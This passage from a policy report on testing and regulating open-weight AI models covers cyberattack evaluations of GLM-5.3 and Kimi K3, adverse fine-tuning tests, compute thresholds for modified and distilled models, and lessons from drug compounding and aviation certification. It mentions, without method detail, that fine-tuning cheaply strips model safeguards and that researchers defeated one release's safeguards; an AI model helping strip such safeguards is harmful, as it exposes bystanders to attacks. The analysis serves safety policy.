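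Three leading open-weight models came out within about ten weeks in the summer of 2026. In UK AISI and CAISI's comparison, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of the 32-step attack on average, and Kimi K3 reached step 17 a month later. GLM-5.3 followed in August. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

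Such scores measure ability rather than harm. A rise from 40 to 44 completed simulated attacks doesn't mean that real attacks will rise by a tenth, because real attacks also depend on how many people want to attack and how well their targets defend themselves. Marginal risk is therefore easier to use for ranking releases than for calculating expected damage.

### What a test of an open-weight release must include

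A hosted service and published weights are different products, even when the model is the same, so a test should examine what users will have.

| Condition | Hosted service | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| With the developer's filters running | Essential, because users get the model this way | Little use, because users can switch the filters off |
| Without safeguards | Useful for estimating the damage if someone steals or jailbreaks the model | Essential |
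| After adverse fine-tuning | Needed only if customers can fine-tune the model | Essential |
| With search and other tools | The tools the service allows | Any tools a user could plausibly add |

Adverse fine-tuning is further training intended to make a model more dangerous. Tests that include it can reveal abilities that ordinary questions miss, but testers need full access to the weights to run them.

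OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two gpt-oss models, before releasing its weights in August 2025. It trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared them with closed and open-weight models on tests of dangerous capabilities. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work.

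The altered versions scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" threshold in both areas. They were at most slightly more capable than other open-weight models in biology, and not substantially more capable overall. Both findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

A regulator could copy this design, but the "worst case" it finds would be only the worst that one team achieved with the methods of the time. OpenAI's researchers are unusually good at training models, and a government institute with less experience might underestimate what attackers could do. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, so a test required by law should give independent testers the same access OpenAI had.

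The result doesn't apply to later models either. In Epoch AI's data, gpt-oss-120b scored about 141 on the general index and o3 scored 147. By April 2026 the open-weight Kimi K2.6 had reached 152, so a developer could no longer assume that an open-weight model was weaker than o3. Epoch AI also puts gpt-oss-120b's training compute at 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold, so a rule based on compute alone would not have required the test.

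This evidence supports using the same capability threshold to decide which open and closed models need testing, and testing the open-weight models that meet it more thoroughly. It doesn't support full testing of every open-weight model, since a quick comparison could clear one that is well below existing open models in every dangerous ability.

### The November 2026 framework

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* in November 2026. Tse and colleagues recommend testing after adverse fine-tuning before any frontier open-weight release. The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

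- **Green:** the developer can publish the weights if the risk is broadly acceptable even for a maliciously fine-tuned copy.
- **Yellow:** the developer limits or stages access, for example by offering a hosted service first or allowing downloads only by approved users.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release until it has re-evaluated the model.

The developer sets the boundaries by considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it makes possible and how well society could cope. The framework calls for an overall judgement and gives no numerical cut-offs. It also says that an ability acceptable in a resilient society could be unacceptable in a less resilient one. This principle is hard to apply to open weights, because people can download them in every country at once.

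Under the framework, the amount of testing depends on how a model compares with the most capable closed models. A model above them would get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, one level with them would get standard tests, and one well below them would get a simplified evaluation. This saves effort, but as is usual with relative thresholds, a dangerous model could qualify for the simplified evaluation just because closed models had improved. Developers are also supposed to check periodically whether a series of small increases calls for a different threshold, which partly guards against this problem.

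Under the framework, developers should also repeat the relevant tests after a material change to the training data, the model's tools or the release method. The framework leaves out loss of control because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk. By that reasoning, tests for loss of control can be the same for open and closed models.

Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then got hosted access, and Z.AI published the weights last. This gave defenders some time to prepare, but Fasano and colleagues defeated the released model's safeguards in most of their attempts. Staging delays the risk of a full release without removing it. Under the framework's standard for the green zone, a developer should be able to show that a maliciously modified copy would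 be acceptably safe. A law could require the developer to submit that evidence before publishing the weights.

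## Modified, distilled and foreign models

Most scope rules are written for developers who train a model from scratch and answer to the regulator. Capable models can also come from developers who modify a released model, train a cheaper one on its outputs, or publish one from a country where the rule has little force.

### Who answers for a modified copy

Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). Most are probably harmless adaptations, and no regulator could examine them all. Lawmakers therefore have to specify which few modifiers should have duties of their own.

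Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that the company then has to document only its changes and new training data. The rule doesn't apply to the original developer. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, any model the developer trains further is still legally the same model.

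For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Modifiers often can't find out how much compute the original model took. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that the threshold for a systemic-risk model is then a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP.

Suppose the model has 100 billion active parameters and its developer trained it on 50 trillion tokens, which gives 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The usual formula then shows how much compute different modifications would take:

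| Modification | Further training | Compute | Share of the one-third line | Modifier becomes a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove safeguards | 10 million tokens | 6 × 10^18 FLOP | 0.00006% | No |
| Teach it about a dangerous field | 300 million tokens | 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP | 0.0018% | No |
| Retrain it heavily | 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 60% | No |
| Retrain it more heavily | 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 120% | Yes |

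The token counts are illustrative, although *Deep Ignorance* used 300 million tokens when it tried to restore missing biological knowledge. A job of that size would take about 100 hours on a single H100 chip at 50% utilisation, and a modifier could repeat it some 55,000 times before reaching the threshold. The fraction measures how much work the modifier did, which is a fair way to decide who should write the documentation but gives almost no indication of whether the modified copy is dangerous.

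A modification can also push a model's total training compute over the EU's systemic-risk threshold. If the original developer used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a modifier adds 2.9 × 10^24, the total is 1.19 × 10^25. The original developer never crossed the threshold, and the modifier used slightly less than a third of the original compute, so the one-third rule doesn't make it a provider. For the model to be classified as a systemic risk, the Commission would have to notice it and designate it.

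California's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become a developer with the full set of duties. Covered models had to exceed 10^26 operations, so this threshold was always less than one third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the EU's threshold is 10^26 and California's would have been 3 × 10^25. The clause would not have applied to the 3 × 10^25 model in the table, which was too small to be covered.

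An earlier version of the bill set a relative threshold, at a quarter of the compute used to train the original model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* points out that developers would have had to disclose that compute to modifiers, who needed it to calculate the threshold. A fixed threshold avoids that disclosure but goes out of date, and the bill let a state agency reset it from 2027.

SB 1047 made the original developer responsible for anticipating cheap modifications to its model. The developer's testing procedure had to cover derivatives as well as the model itself, and explain how it assessed the risks of changes made after training. The developer also had to take reasonable care that derivatives would not cause mass casualties or similar harm. The shutdown duty, however, covered only copies the developer controlled.

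This is the better approach for modifications that cost a few hundred dollars, because the original developer can test for them once, before release. Open-weight developers may object that it makes them responsible for what strangers do. The bill limited that liability to harms the developer's own work had caused or materially enabled. A law could limit it further by requiring tests only of copies that someone could make within a set budget, such as $1 million of further training.

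The bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this left out a copy that someone had stripped of its safeguards for $200, unless that person had also combined it with other software. The duty to assess later modifications was broad enough to cover much of the gap, but a drafter who borrows the definition should leave out the cost floor.

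A law that makes the original developer responsible can also cover modifiers. Some modifiers are easy to find. Applied Compute, for example, sells fine-tuning of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and describes the method in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026). A law could require any company that knowingly removes a model's safeguards or adds a dangerous ability to test the modified model, however little compute the company used. Ansari cites work by Williams and colleagues that favours starting with duties on original developers and voluntary guidance for modifiers, before any direct regulation of modifiers. That order makes sense for ordinary adaptations, but less sense for someone who publishes a version built for attacks.

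### Distillation and the compute count

Distillation lets a developer skip much of the expensive work of producing an ability from scratch. The Next Web reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had accused Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of distilling Claude through 25,000 fake accounts and 29 million exchanges.

Even a campaign of that size involves little compute. Suppose each exchange produced 2,000 tokens and the older model had 200 billion active parameters. Both figures are guesses. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating the answers took:

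2 × (2 × 10^11) × (5.8 × 10^10) ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP

This is about 0.2% of the EU's threshold. Now suppose that the new model has 30 billion active parameters, that its developer trained it on 15 trillion ordinary tokens plus these answers, and that the older model took 10^26 FLOP to train. The total depends on what the rule counts:

| What the rule counts | Total | Above 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
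| Training the new model | 2.71 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| The same, plus generating the answers | 2.73 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| The same, plus training the older model | 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes |

Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, as the EU does when the data are private, therefore makes almost no difference here. It matters more when a developer generates training data in bulk. Producing five trillion tokens with the same older model would add 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

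If the rule counted the older model's training toward the threshold, it would cover the new model. It would also cover every hobbyist's small model trained on a chatbot's answers, so it would need a lower limit to exclude them. A developer that used fake accounts is also unlikely to admit which model it copied.

Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, shows how capable a model below the threshold can be. It has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to InfoQ's *Kimi's K2 Opensource Language Model Supports Dynamic Resource Availability and New Optimizer* (2025). The formula gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the EU's threshold. The model's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), says that it beat most open and closed models in tests without extended reasoning and was closing the gap with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's uncertain estimate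 is that Opus 4 used 50 times as much compute as Kimi K2.

Moonshot trained K2 partly on simulated tasks and worked examples it generated itself, which is not evidence that it copied a rival. Better algorithms may explain much of K2's performance, but a compute threshold does not cover the model whatever the explanation.

A capability threshold avoids the problem because it applies wherever an ability came from. But the choice of test matters more for distilled models, because they may copy some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be why K3 did so much worse on cyberattacks than on popular benchmarks. A small model distilled from answers about virology alone could be dangerous despite poor general scores, so the screening test should include questions on each danger.

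Drafters could also require developers to declare whether they trained on a covered model's outputs, and treat a "yes" as a reason to run the screening test. Some developers would lie, but a false declaration would be a clear offence that the regulator could pursue.

### Kimi K3

The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* announcement said that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but consistently beat the other models tested. Cheung and Wang note that it topped a leaderboard for coding website user interfaces, based on blind comparisons by developers.

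UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing institutes, published their joint assessment of K3 on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. K3 scored 32% on a benchmark of writing software exploits, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open-weight models. The two best closed models finished the simulated network attack in six and seven of their ten runs, while K3 finished it in one. The institutes ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They also switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison is of what the models can do, and ordinary users of the closed models would get less help.

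Two governments tested K3 before its open release, but the testing gave them no power to delay the release. If they had found that K3 was much more dangerous, they could have warned potential victims and asked Moonshot to wait.

K3's compute is harder to establish. Moonshot AI's model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Each trillion tokens of training therefore takes about 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the model would cross the EU's threshold at about 16 trillion tokens and reach 10^26 FLOP at about 160 trillion. If Moonshot used the same 15.5 trillion tokens as for K2, the first stage of training took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold.

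Reinforcement learning would add to K3's training compute and could have taken the total past 10^25 FLOP. It ran in 51 million separate test environments, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. K3 is probably well below 10^26 FLOP, so the FRONTIER Act would not cover it even if Moonshot were an American company. A rule that covers any model within a year of the best would include it.

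### Where a national rule can act

The policy consultant Joseph Hoefer told Axios that the White House's voluntary framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". A government that wants to reach foreign open-weight models can act at four points.

| Point of control | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model before release, if the developer wants access to the market | Developers with no business or assets in the country |
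| Hosting site | Casual downloads and the best-known copies | Foreign sites, private copies and direct file sharing |
| Cloud provider | People who rent hardware to run large models | People with their own hardware, and customers of foreign clouds |
| Business user | Hospitals, banks, government suppliers and other law-abiding organisations | Criminals and foreign attackers |

**The developer** is the only one of the four who can test a model before anyone else has it. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign developers who offer a model in Europe, and Moonshot has commercial reasons to comply, because it sells hosted access and seeks a share of revenue from other companies that host its models. But a foreign developer can decline to serve the EU market. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that an original developer keeps its duties unless it explicitly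 excludes distribution in the EU. If it does, the Commission can pursue only the companies that bring the model into the EU, even though people there can still download the weights.

The United States has fewer legal options, and Cheung and Wang write that it has none for controlling published weights. A January 2025 rule would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models but left published ones alone, and the government dropped it two days before it was due to take effect. Officials have since considered putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence. This would punish the developers but would not involve testing their models.

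**Hosting sites** could refuse to carry a frontier model without proof of testing. Requiring this of Hugging Face would make untested models harder to find, and might persuade a developer that wants publicity to get its model tested. But Moonshot also links to ModelScope, a Chinese site, and a determined user needs only one working copy. To stop such a user, the check would have to come before the first upload anywhere, which a national law can't guarantee.

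**Cloud providers** matter most for the largest models. At half a byte per parameter, K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 18 H100 chips. Few individuals own that much hardware. A law could require cloud companies to check their customers' identities and keep records, as several researchers cited by Ansari propose. However, 18 chips is a small order, and such proposals were aimed at customers who rent thousands of chips for months. Spotting misuse would mean monitoring what customers do with the model, which raises privacy problems.

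Ansari also finds that fine-tuning defeats controls built into the model but that controls run by the platform can survive it. None of the 20 mechanisms in Ansari's review was adequate against a state with advanced capabilities. Models that fit on consumer hardware can run without a cloud provider, so control through the provider weakens as developers make smaller models more capable.

**Business users** are the easiest to regulate and the least relevant to deliberate misuse, as Amodei argued about a ban on Chinese models. Regulating business users makes more sense as protection against other dangers, such as hidden flaws in a model that runs a power station. In 2025 the Trump administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Liability would make hosts more careful, but it would also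 drive some to drop Chinese models without testing them.

Lawmakers can combine these measures, for example by requiring foreign developers to test their models and forbidding large hosts and cloud companies from offering untested frontier models. That would cover most legitimate use, but it would not stop an attacker abroad from running K3.

### China's rules on open releases

In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) has no doubt that China's government could stop Chinese developers from publishing weights. So far the government has mostly chosen not to. MOFCOM's October 2026 draft, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), adds 23 AI technologies to China's export control list and requires companies to register certain exports until the final version takes effect.

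The draft treats hosted access and weights differently. In a question-and-answer text published by iFeng as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry said that installing a restricted model abroad counts as an export, but offering it through an app or programming interface doesn't. Open-source release would need a licence, which officials would grant automatically and almost at once. The controls would not cover technology that is already public.

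The prohibited list includes technology for generating malicious code with AI, and the restricted list includes AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. A frontier model can do some of both, so whether it is covered depends largely on how officials apply the definitions to general-purpose models. Exporters decide for themselves whether the interim registration applies to them, which risks the "null compliance" seen in New York.

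Early signs suggest light regulation. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and gone ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), which relied on an account linked to the state broadcaster. The published explanations describe a licence and a register but no safety test that a model must pass.

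Cheung and Wang describe a stricter proposal by Chen Bing of Nankai University, which would let basic models be released after a filing, require security assessments for frontier models, and in principle keep the most sensitive ones closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to bar the release of weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Neither proposal is law, but either would set a capability threshold for open weights.

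DeepSeek has moved in that direction on its own. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), its policy of 3 December requires separate approval for hosted and open-weight release, and compares each candidate with the strongest downloadable model and the leading closed ones. The structure is sensible, but the open-weight baseline will rise with every release, and DeepSeek can change the policy at any time.

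Webster thinks Beijing would intervene if the security risks outweighed the economic and reputational benefits, perhaps after a serious incident or a demonstration that a model could help make a pathogen. Chinese officials may also expect American companies to encounter new dangers first, giving China some months to react. Relying on this would work only if the American companies report what they find and Chinese testers look for the same dangers.

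### The case for international testing

Amodei argues for global tests because if one country tests its own developers and another doesn't, people everywhere can download the untested model, including people in the country with the tests.

A national rule still prevents domestic developers from releasing untested models, and the assessment of K3 shows that governments can examine a foreign model without help from the developer's government. An international agreement would not need to include every country at the start. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so an agreement between those two governments could cover most of the problem.

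The United States and China have different interests in how open-weight models are tested. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder told investors China has only 5% of America's computing power. They argue that open releases help make up for the shortage by letting developers around the world improve Chinese models. A test that delayed open-weight releases would therefore hurt China more than the United States. China is also building its own forum for AI rules, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding members. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that the popularity of Chinese open models strengthens that effort.

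In September, the United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Neither is an agreement to test models, but the dialogue could start with a short list of shared dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and a promise by each government to test its developers' models for these dangers before the developers publish weights.

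Such a promise would be easier to check for open-weight models than for closed ones, because other governments could repeat the agreed tests themselves. They could discover a breach within weeks, but by then it would be too late to recall the weights.

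## How medicines and aviation law decide what must be tested

Laws on medicines and aircraft require tests before a product reaches the public, and both exempt some small makers and amateurs. People on both sides of the dispute over AI testing cite these laws, usually without saying which parts they would copy.

### Who makes the comparison

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known version of the argument in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He compares AI with cars, airplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill large numbers of people if companies design or operate them badly. He would model AI regulation on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A qualified outside body would test models above a compute threshold for cyber risks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government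 could then block or reverse a release. Anthropic's companion proposal adds the financial conditions described earlier.

The products on Amodei's list come under different kinds of law. Drug companies and aircraft makers need the US government's approval before they sell a new product. Car makers instead certify for themselves that a new car meets federal safety standards, and the regulator tests samples and can order recalls. Amodei's proposal is closer to the rules for drugs and aircraft.

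In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which AI models would be released after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines in the United States. Just Security notes that Mike Posner, who directs a business and human rights centre at New York University, had made a similar proposal. The AI Now Institute, a research group, traces calls for an "FDA for AI" back to 2017, before today's frontier models existed.

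The June order ruled out mandatory approval, but *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that a mandatory scheme would need the order's cyber benchmark anyway.

David Sacks has attacked both comparisons. In June he said an "FDA for AI" could lose the United States its race with China, because the American lead was only six to nine months and "every month counts", as Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reported. In August he joked about a "DMV for AI". A DMV licenses drivers but doesn't approve car designs, so that comparison would suit a licence for AI users better than a test of AI models.

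Kahn answers that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting vehicles, and that regulation isn't the main reason a few companies dominate the car industry. He also repeats a quip by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to follow more rules than OpenAI or Anthropic.

Whether Sacks is right to worry about delay depends on which timetable lawmakers copy. Amodei says drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, and he wants faster approval for those developed with AI. Waiting seven to eight years would be absurd for an AI model. A 30-day review that delayed a release by the full 30 days would use up between a ninth and a sixth of the lead Sacks described.

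*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) is the most careful study of the drug comparison. It defines "approval regulation" as a system in which a regulator makes a company test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company can go ahead. The regulator usually demands stronger evidence than the company would want for itself, so the company tests more. A company with other products in development also has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator.

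AI developers release new models every few months, so the same incentive could work on them. It would be weaker for a start-up that plans to publish one impressive open-weight model and then sell itself.

### Which medicines need approval

Since 1938, companies have needed an approved application before selling any new drug in the United States, according to the FDA's *New Drug Application (NDA)*. The agency decides whether the drug is safe and effective for its proposed use, whether its benefits outweigh its risks, and whether its label and manufacturing methods are adequate.

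The drug approval rule has no company-size threshold, so a company with two employees needs the same approval as a multinational. It covers every "new" drug unless an exemption applies. A drug is legally new if experts don't generally recognise it as safe and effective for the use on its label.

By contrast, AI scope rules mostly cover a model only once it crosses a threshold. This difference matters most for products that lawmakers didn't anticipate. An unusual drug stays off the market until its maker gets approval, while an unusual AI model, such as an efficient one just below a compute threshold, can be released untested.

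Covering every new AI model by default would be unworkable because so many people upload models to Hugging Face. Medicines law has the same problem on a smaller scale and handles it with lighter regulatory routes.

One is for investigational use. A company needs the FDA's permission before it tests a drug on people, and then runs trials in three phases with growing numbers of subjects, as the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* explains. The company can normally start 30 days after the FDA receives its application unless the agency objects. The requirements are lighter than those for selling a drug because a trial exposes fewer people, who have agreed to take part and are monitored by doctors.

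This path also involves the regulator before anything goes on sale. Most AI proposals impose their main duties at release, which is too late for an incident like the July break-in at Hugging Face. An AI version of the investigational stage could require notice and basic containment before a developer runs dangerous-capability tests with safeguards reduced.

Familiar over-the-counter products follow another path. The FDA began writing "monographs" for these in 1972. Each one lists the permitted ingredients, doses and labels for a type of product, such as antacids, and any company that follows it can sell its product without individual approval. A company that adds an unlisted ingredient loses the exemption. An AI regulator could similarly list open-weight models it has already assessed, along with changes anyone can make to them without new tests.

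The exemption for pharmacy compounding has the most to teach a drafter, because it went badly wrong.

### The New England Compounding Center

Compounding means mixing or altering a drug for a particular patient. A pharmacist might leave out a dye the patient is allergic to, or turn a pill into a liquid for someone who can't swallow pills. The Congressional Research Service's *Drug Compounding* (2018) explains that compounded drugs legally count as new drugs, but that it wasn't practical for pharmacies to get approval for each one. States supervised the pharmacies, and the FDA mostly left them alone.

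During the 1990s some pharmacies began producing compounded drugs in large quantities. Congress responded in 1997 with a law that set conditions for the exemption. A pharmacist could compound a drug only for an identified patient with a prescription, or in limited quantities in advance for regular customers. The pharmacy couldn't make copies of commercial drugs "regularly or in inordinate amounts", a phrase the law left officials to define. The pharmacy also couldn't advertise particular compounded drugs.

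Pharmacies challenged the advertising ban, and in 2002 the Supreme Court found it unconstitutional. The court didn't decide whether the rest of the section was still valid. The FDA considered the whole section invalid, but in 2008 a federal appeals court held that most of it was still valid. The agency then applied the section only in the states under that court's jurisdiction.

Meanwhile, compounding companies kept growing. *The Case for Clarifying FDA Authority* (2013), a staff report from the Senate's health committee (HELP), describes dozens and possibly hundreds of companies making large batches of high-risk drugs for national sale under roughly the same supervision as a local pharmacy. When the FDA tested samples of compounded drugs in 2001 and 2006, about a third failed at least one standard quality test.

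One of these companies was the New England Compounding Center (NECC) in Massachusetts. Between 2002 and 2012 it drew at least 52 reports of harm or defects. Its owners opened a second company, Ameridose, whose drugs were available to 3,000 hospitals by 2012. FDA staff drafted a warning letter to Ameridose after inspections in 2008, but concerns over a single sentence held it up for months, and the agency then decided the case was too old to pursue.

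In 2012 the New England Compounding Center shipped three batches of a steroid injection contaminated with mould. It sent 17,675 vials to 75 clinics and other facilities in 23 states, and 13,534 people may have been exposed, according to *Estimated Deaths and Illnesses Averted During Fungal Meningitis Outbreak* (Smith, Derado and colleagues, 2015). CDC's *Multistate Outbreak of Fungal Meningitis and Other Infections* (2015) gives a final count of 753 infections and 64 deaths.

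The Senate staff put much of the blame on unclear law, but they also found that the FDA had no proper inspection criteria for these cases and that its lawyers let decisions stall. A clearer scope rule would have removed the agency's best excuse for inaction, but the agency might still not have acted.

FDA's *Framework for Pharmacy Compounding* (November 2012) proposed defining traditional compounding clearly, leaving it to the states, and applying federal standards to riskier compounding. This would replace the search for a single line between pharmacies and manufacturers. A year later, Congress passed a law along these lines that created a middle category, the "outsourcing facility", described in FDA's *Information for Outsourcing Facilities*.

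| | Compounding pharmacy | Outsourcing facility | Drug manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA approval for each new drug | No | No | Yes |
| Federal manufacturing standards | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prescription for an identified patient | Yes, apart from limited advance batches | No | No |
| Registration with the FDA | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of harm to the FDA | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main inspector | State | FDA | FDA |

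Drug compounders face the full rules for manufacturers unless they qualify for lighter ones. Registering as an outsourcing facility is voluntary, but a company that breaks the conditions for pharmacies and doesn't register gets no exemption. By January 2018 the FDA had inspected compounders more than 400 times, sent over 150 warning letters and overseen 120 recalls.

An exemption for open-weight models could go wrong in the same way. Lawmakers who picture hobbyists and university labs might exempt anyone who publishes weights, just as regulators pictured a pharmacist helping one patient. The exemption would then cover a model as large as Kimi K3. The 1997 law did mention quantity, but its wording was too vague to stop a company willing to contest it.

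Compounding pharmacies also didn't have to register with the FDA or report harm to it, though this information would have shown that they had outgrown the exemption. An AI law can avoid this problem by asking exempt developers near the threshold for a short notice before release, with the model's estimated compute and a few benchmark results.

The 2002 ruling also shows that a challenge to one clause can put a whole scope rule in doubt for a decade. AI testing laws are likely to face free-speech challenges. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay opposing drug-style approval for AI, says that requiring it for software that generates speech would probably be an "unconstitutional prior restraint". Whether or not courts agree, drafters should write the scope rule so that it still works if a court strikes out a neighbouring clause, and state in the law that it remains in force.

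A cap on sales volume is a sensible way to keep a drug compounder small, because a contaminated batch does more harm the more vials the company sells. A volume cap would not work for open-weight models, because publishing the weights once is enough to supply everyone. The equivalent for them is a limit on capability.

### Which aircraft need certification

An American aircraft maker normally needs a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of a design, and then approval of its factory. Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate. To get a type certificate, the maker shows through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets published standards, which are strictest for airliners. Under FAA guidance for airliners, a failure that would cause a catastrophe is acceptable only if it is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours.

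US aviation rules have several lighter classes:

| Class | Main limits | Who checks the design | Who bears most of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered ultralight | One seat, under 254 pounds empty, at most 5 gallons of fuel and 55 knots, for sport or recreation only | Nobody, and the pilot needs no licence | The pilot |
| Amateur-built aircraft | Amateurs must have built more than half of it for their own education or recreation, and it can't carry paying passengers | Nobody approves the design, but the FAA or its representative inspects the finished aircraft | The builder, and passengers who know it is experimental |
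| Light-sport aircraft, under the 2025 rule | For airplanes, at most four seats and 250 knots, with a stall speed of no more than 61 knots | The maker, which declares that the design meets industry standards accepted by the FAA | The pilot and passengers |
| Small drone | Under 55 pounds, at most 100 mph and normally 400 feet up, within the operator's sight | Usually nobody | People on the ground |

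Weight and speed limits work here because they restrict the damage a crash can do. Most of the other limits keep strangers out of danger. Ultralight pilots can't fly over towns or crowds, and a homemade plane has to make its first flights in an assigned test area. The government lets people take large risks with their own lives, and smaller risks with the lives of passengers who have been warned.

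Drones have nobody on board, so the rules mainly protect bystanders. A drone can fly over people with few restrictions if it weighs no more than 0.55 pounds and has no exposed blades that could cut someone. For some heavier drones, the maker has to show that a collision would cause no worse an injury than an impact of a set energy would. The FAA treats this test as a direct measure of harm and weight as a rough substitute.

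The light-sport rule changed in a similar way. The 2004 version limited most of these aircraft to 1,320 pounds, two seats and 120 knots. The weight limit gave makers a reason to leave out heavier structure and safety equipment. In 2025 the FAA dropped it and relied more on stall speed, the slowest speed at which the wings can still hold the aircraft up, because a plane that can land slowly hits with less force in a crash. Regulators moved from a number that was easy to check to one more closely tied to the danger, as they would if they replaced a compute threshold with a capability threshold.

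If lawmakers applied aviation's reasoning to AI, they would exempt a student's small model because it can't do much harm, but they would not exempt a frontier model just because its developer releases the weights for free. People who download the model accept its risks in return for its benefits, but the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered virus made no such choice. Supporters of an open-weight exemption would have to argue that open release makes bystanders safer overall, for instance by helping defenders, which is an empirical claim with little data behind it.

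Homemade aircraft resemble open weights in one way, because designers sell plans that anyone can follow. But building the plane takes a great deal of work, and an inspector checks each one before it flies. Someone who downloads a model's weights gets a finished product that nobody inspects.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Both regimes also have to decide when a changed product needs new tests, and aviation's most serious recent failure began with that decision.

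Boeing got the type certificate for the original 737 in 1967. For the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, it applied to amend that certificate rather than seek a new one. This was legal and common. It let Boeing meet older standards for some parts of the design and argue more easily that 737 pilots needed little retraining. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if the MAX required simulator training.

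The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The software relied on one sensor, and Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction within seconds. FAA officials let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual without knowing how much more powerful it had become.

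Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. An international panel of regulators later found that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as a complete system, and that the FAA had received information about it in fragments. The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees.

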